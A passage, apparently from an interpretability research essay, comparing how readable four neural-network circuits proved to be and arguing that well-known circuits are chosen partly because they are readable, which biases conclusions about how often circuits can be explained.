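| Decisive test input | Yes | All inputs, but not enough alone | Partly | No |
| Best evidence | Weights | Weights and replacement | Interventions on heads | Interventions on training |

The clearest lesson, from BERT, is that a sudden change with a large effect on the loss is not enough to make a mechanism readable. Modular addition shows that a readable circuit can have many parts, rather than just two heads, if those parts repeat a few roles. For the name circuit, a simple rule and a good set of contrasting sentences were enough to locate the important heads and give most of them a role, but not to derive the algorithm from the weights.

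The two circuits that researchers could read from the weights were both in very small models trained from scratch. This suggests that the choice of model explains much of the success, but doesn't prove it. The small models also had simpler tasks and better tests, and we have only four of the 64 possible combinations of the six features. Nor does a small model guarantee a readable circuit, since many of Zhong and colleagues' tiny networks had no clean circles.

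### Circuits become famous because they are readable

These circuits are not a random sample. Wang and colleagues say they chose their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". Because they were looking for a circuit they could explain, their success is weak evidence of how often one could explain a circuit chosen for some other reason.

Researchers then return to the same circuit because it is well known. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the name task because it has "the right shape" and because others had already described the heads involved. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses it because the roles of the heads were settled in advance. These are sensible reasons, but as a result a few circuits receive most of the checking. An AI tool that appears to rediscover this circuit may also be repeating what it learned in training. In an example from *Pitfalls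 in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the main classes of head and gives the numbers of individual heads, though it credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

Selection can also distort a comparison like the one above. Suppose a simple rule and a simple model both help a circuit become famous, and it needs at least one of them. Famous circuits without a simple rule will then nearly always come from simple models, even if the two features are unrelated in networks generally. One feature will seem to make up for the lack of the other because the circuits with neither never became well known.

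A better approach would be to choose the networks first and then count how many are readable. Zhong and colleagues came closest to this. To test whether networks with familiar algorithms were "the exception or the rule", they trained many networks on one task and reported the share with clear circles. For induction heads and the name circuit, there is no comparable count of the circuits that researchers examined and gave up on.
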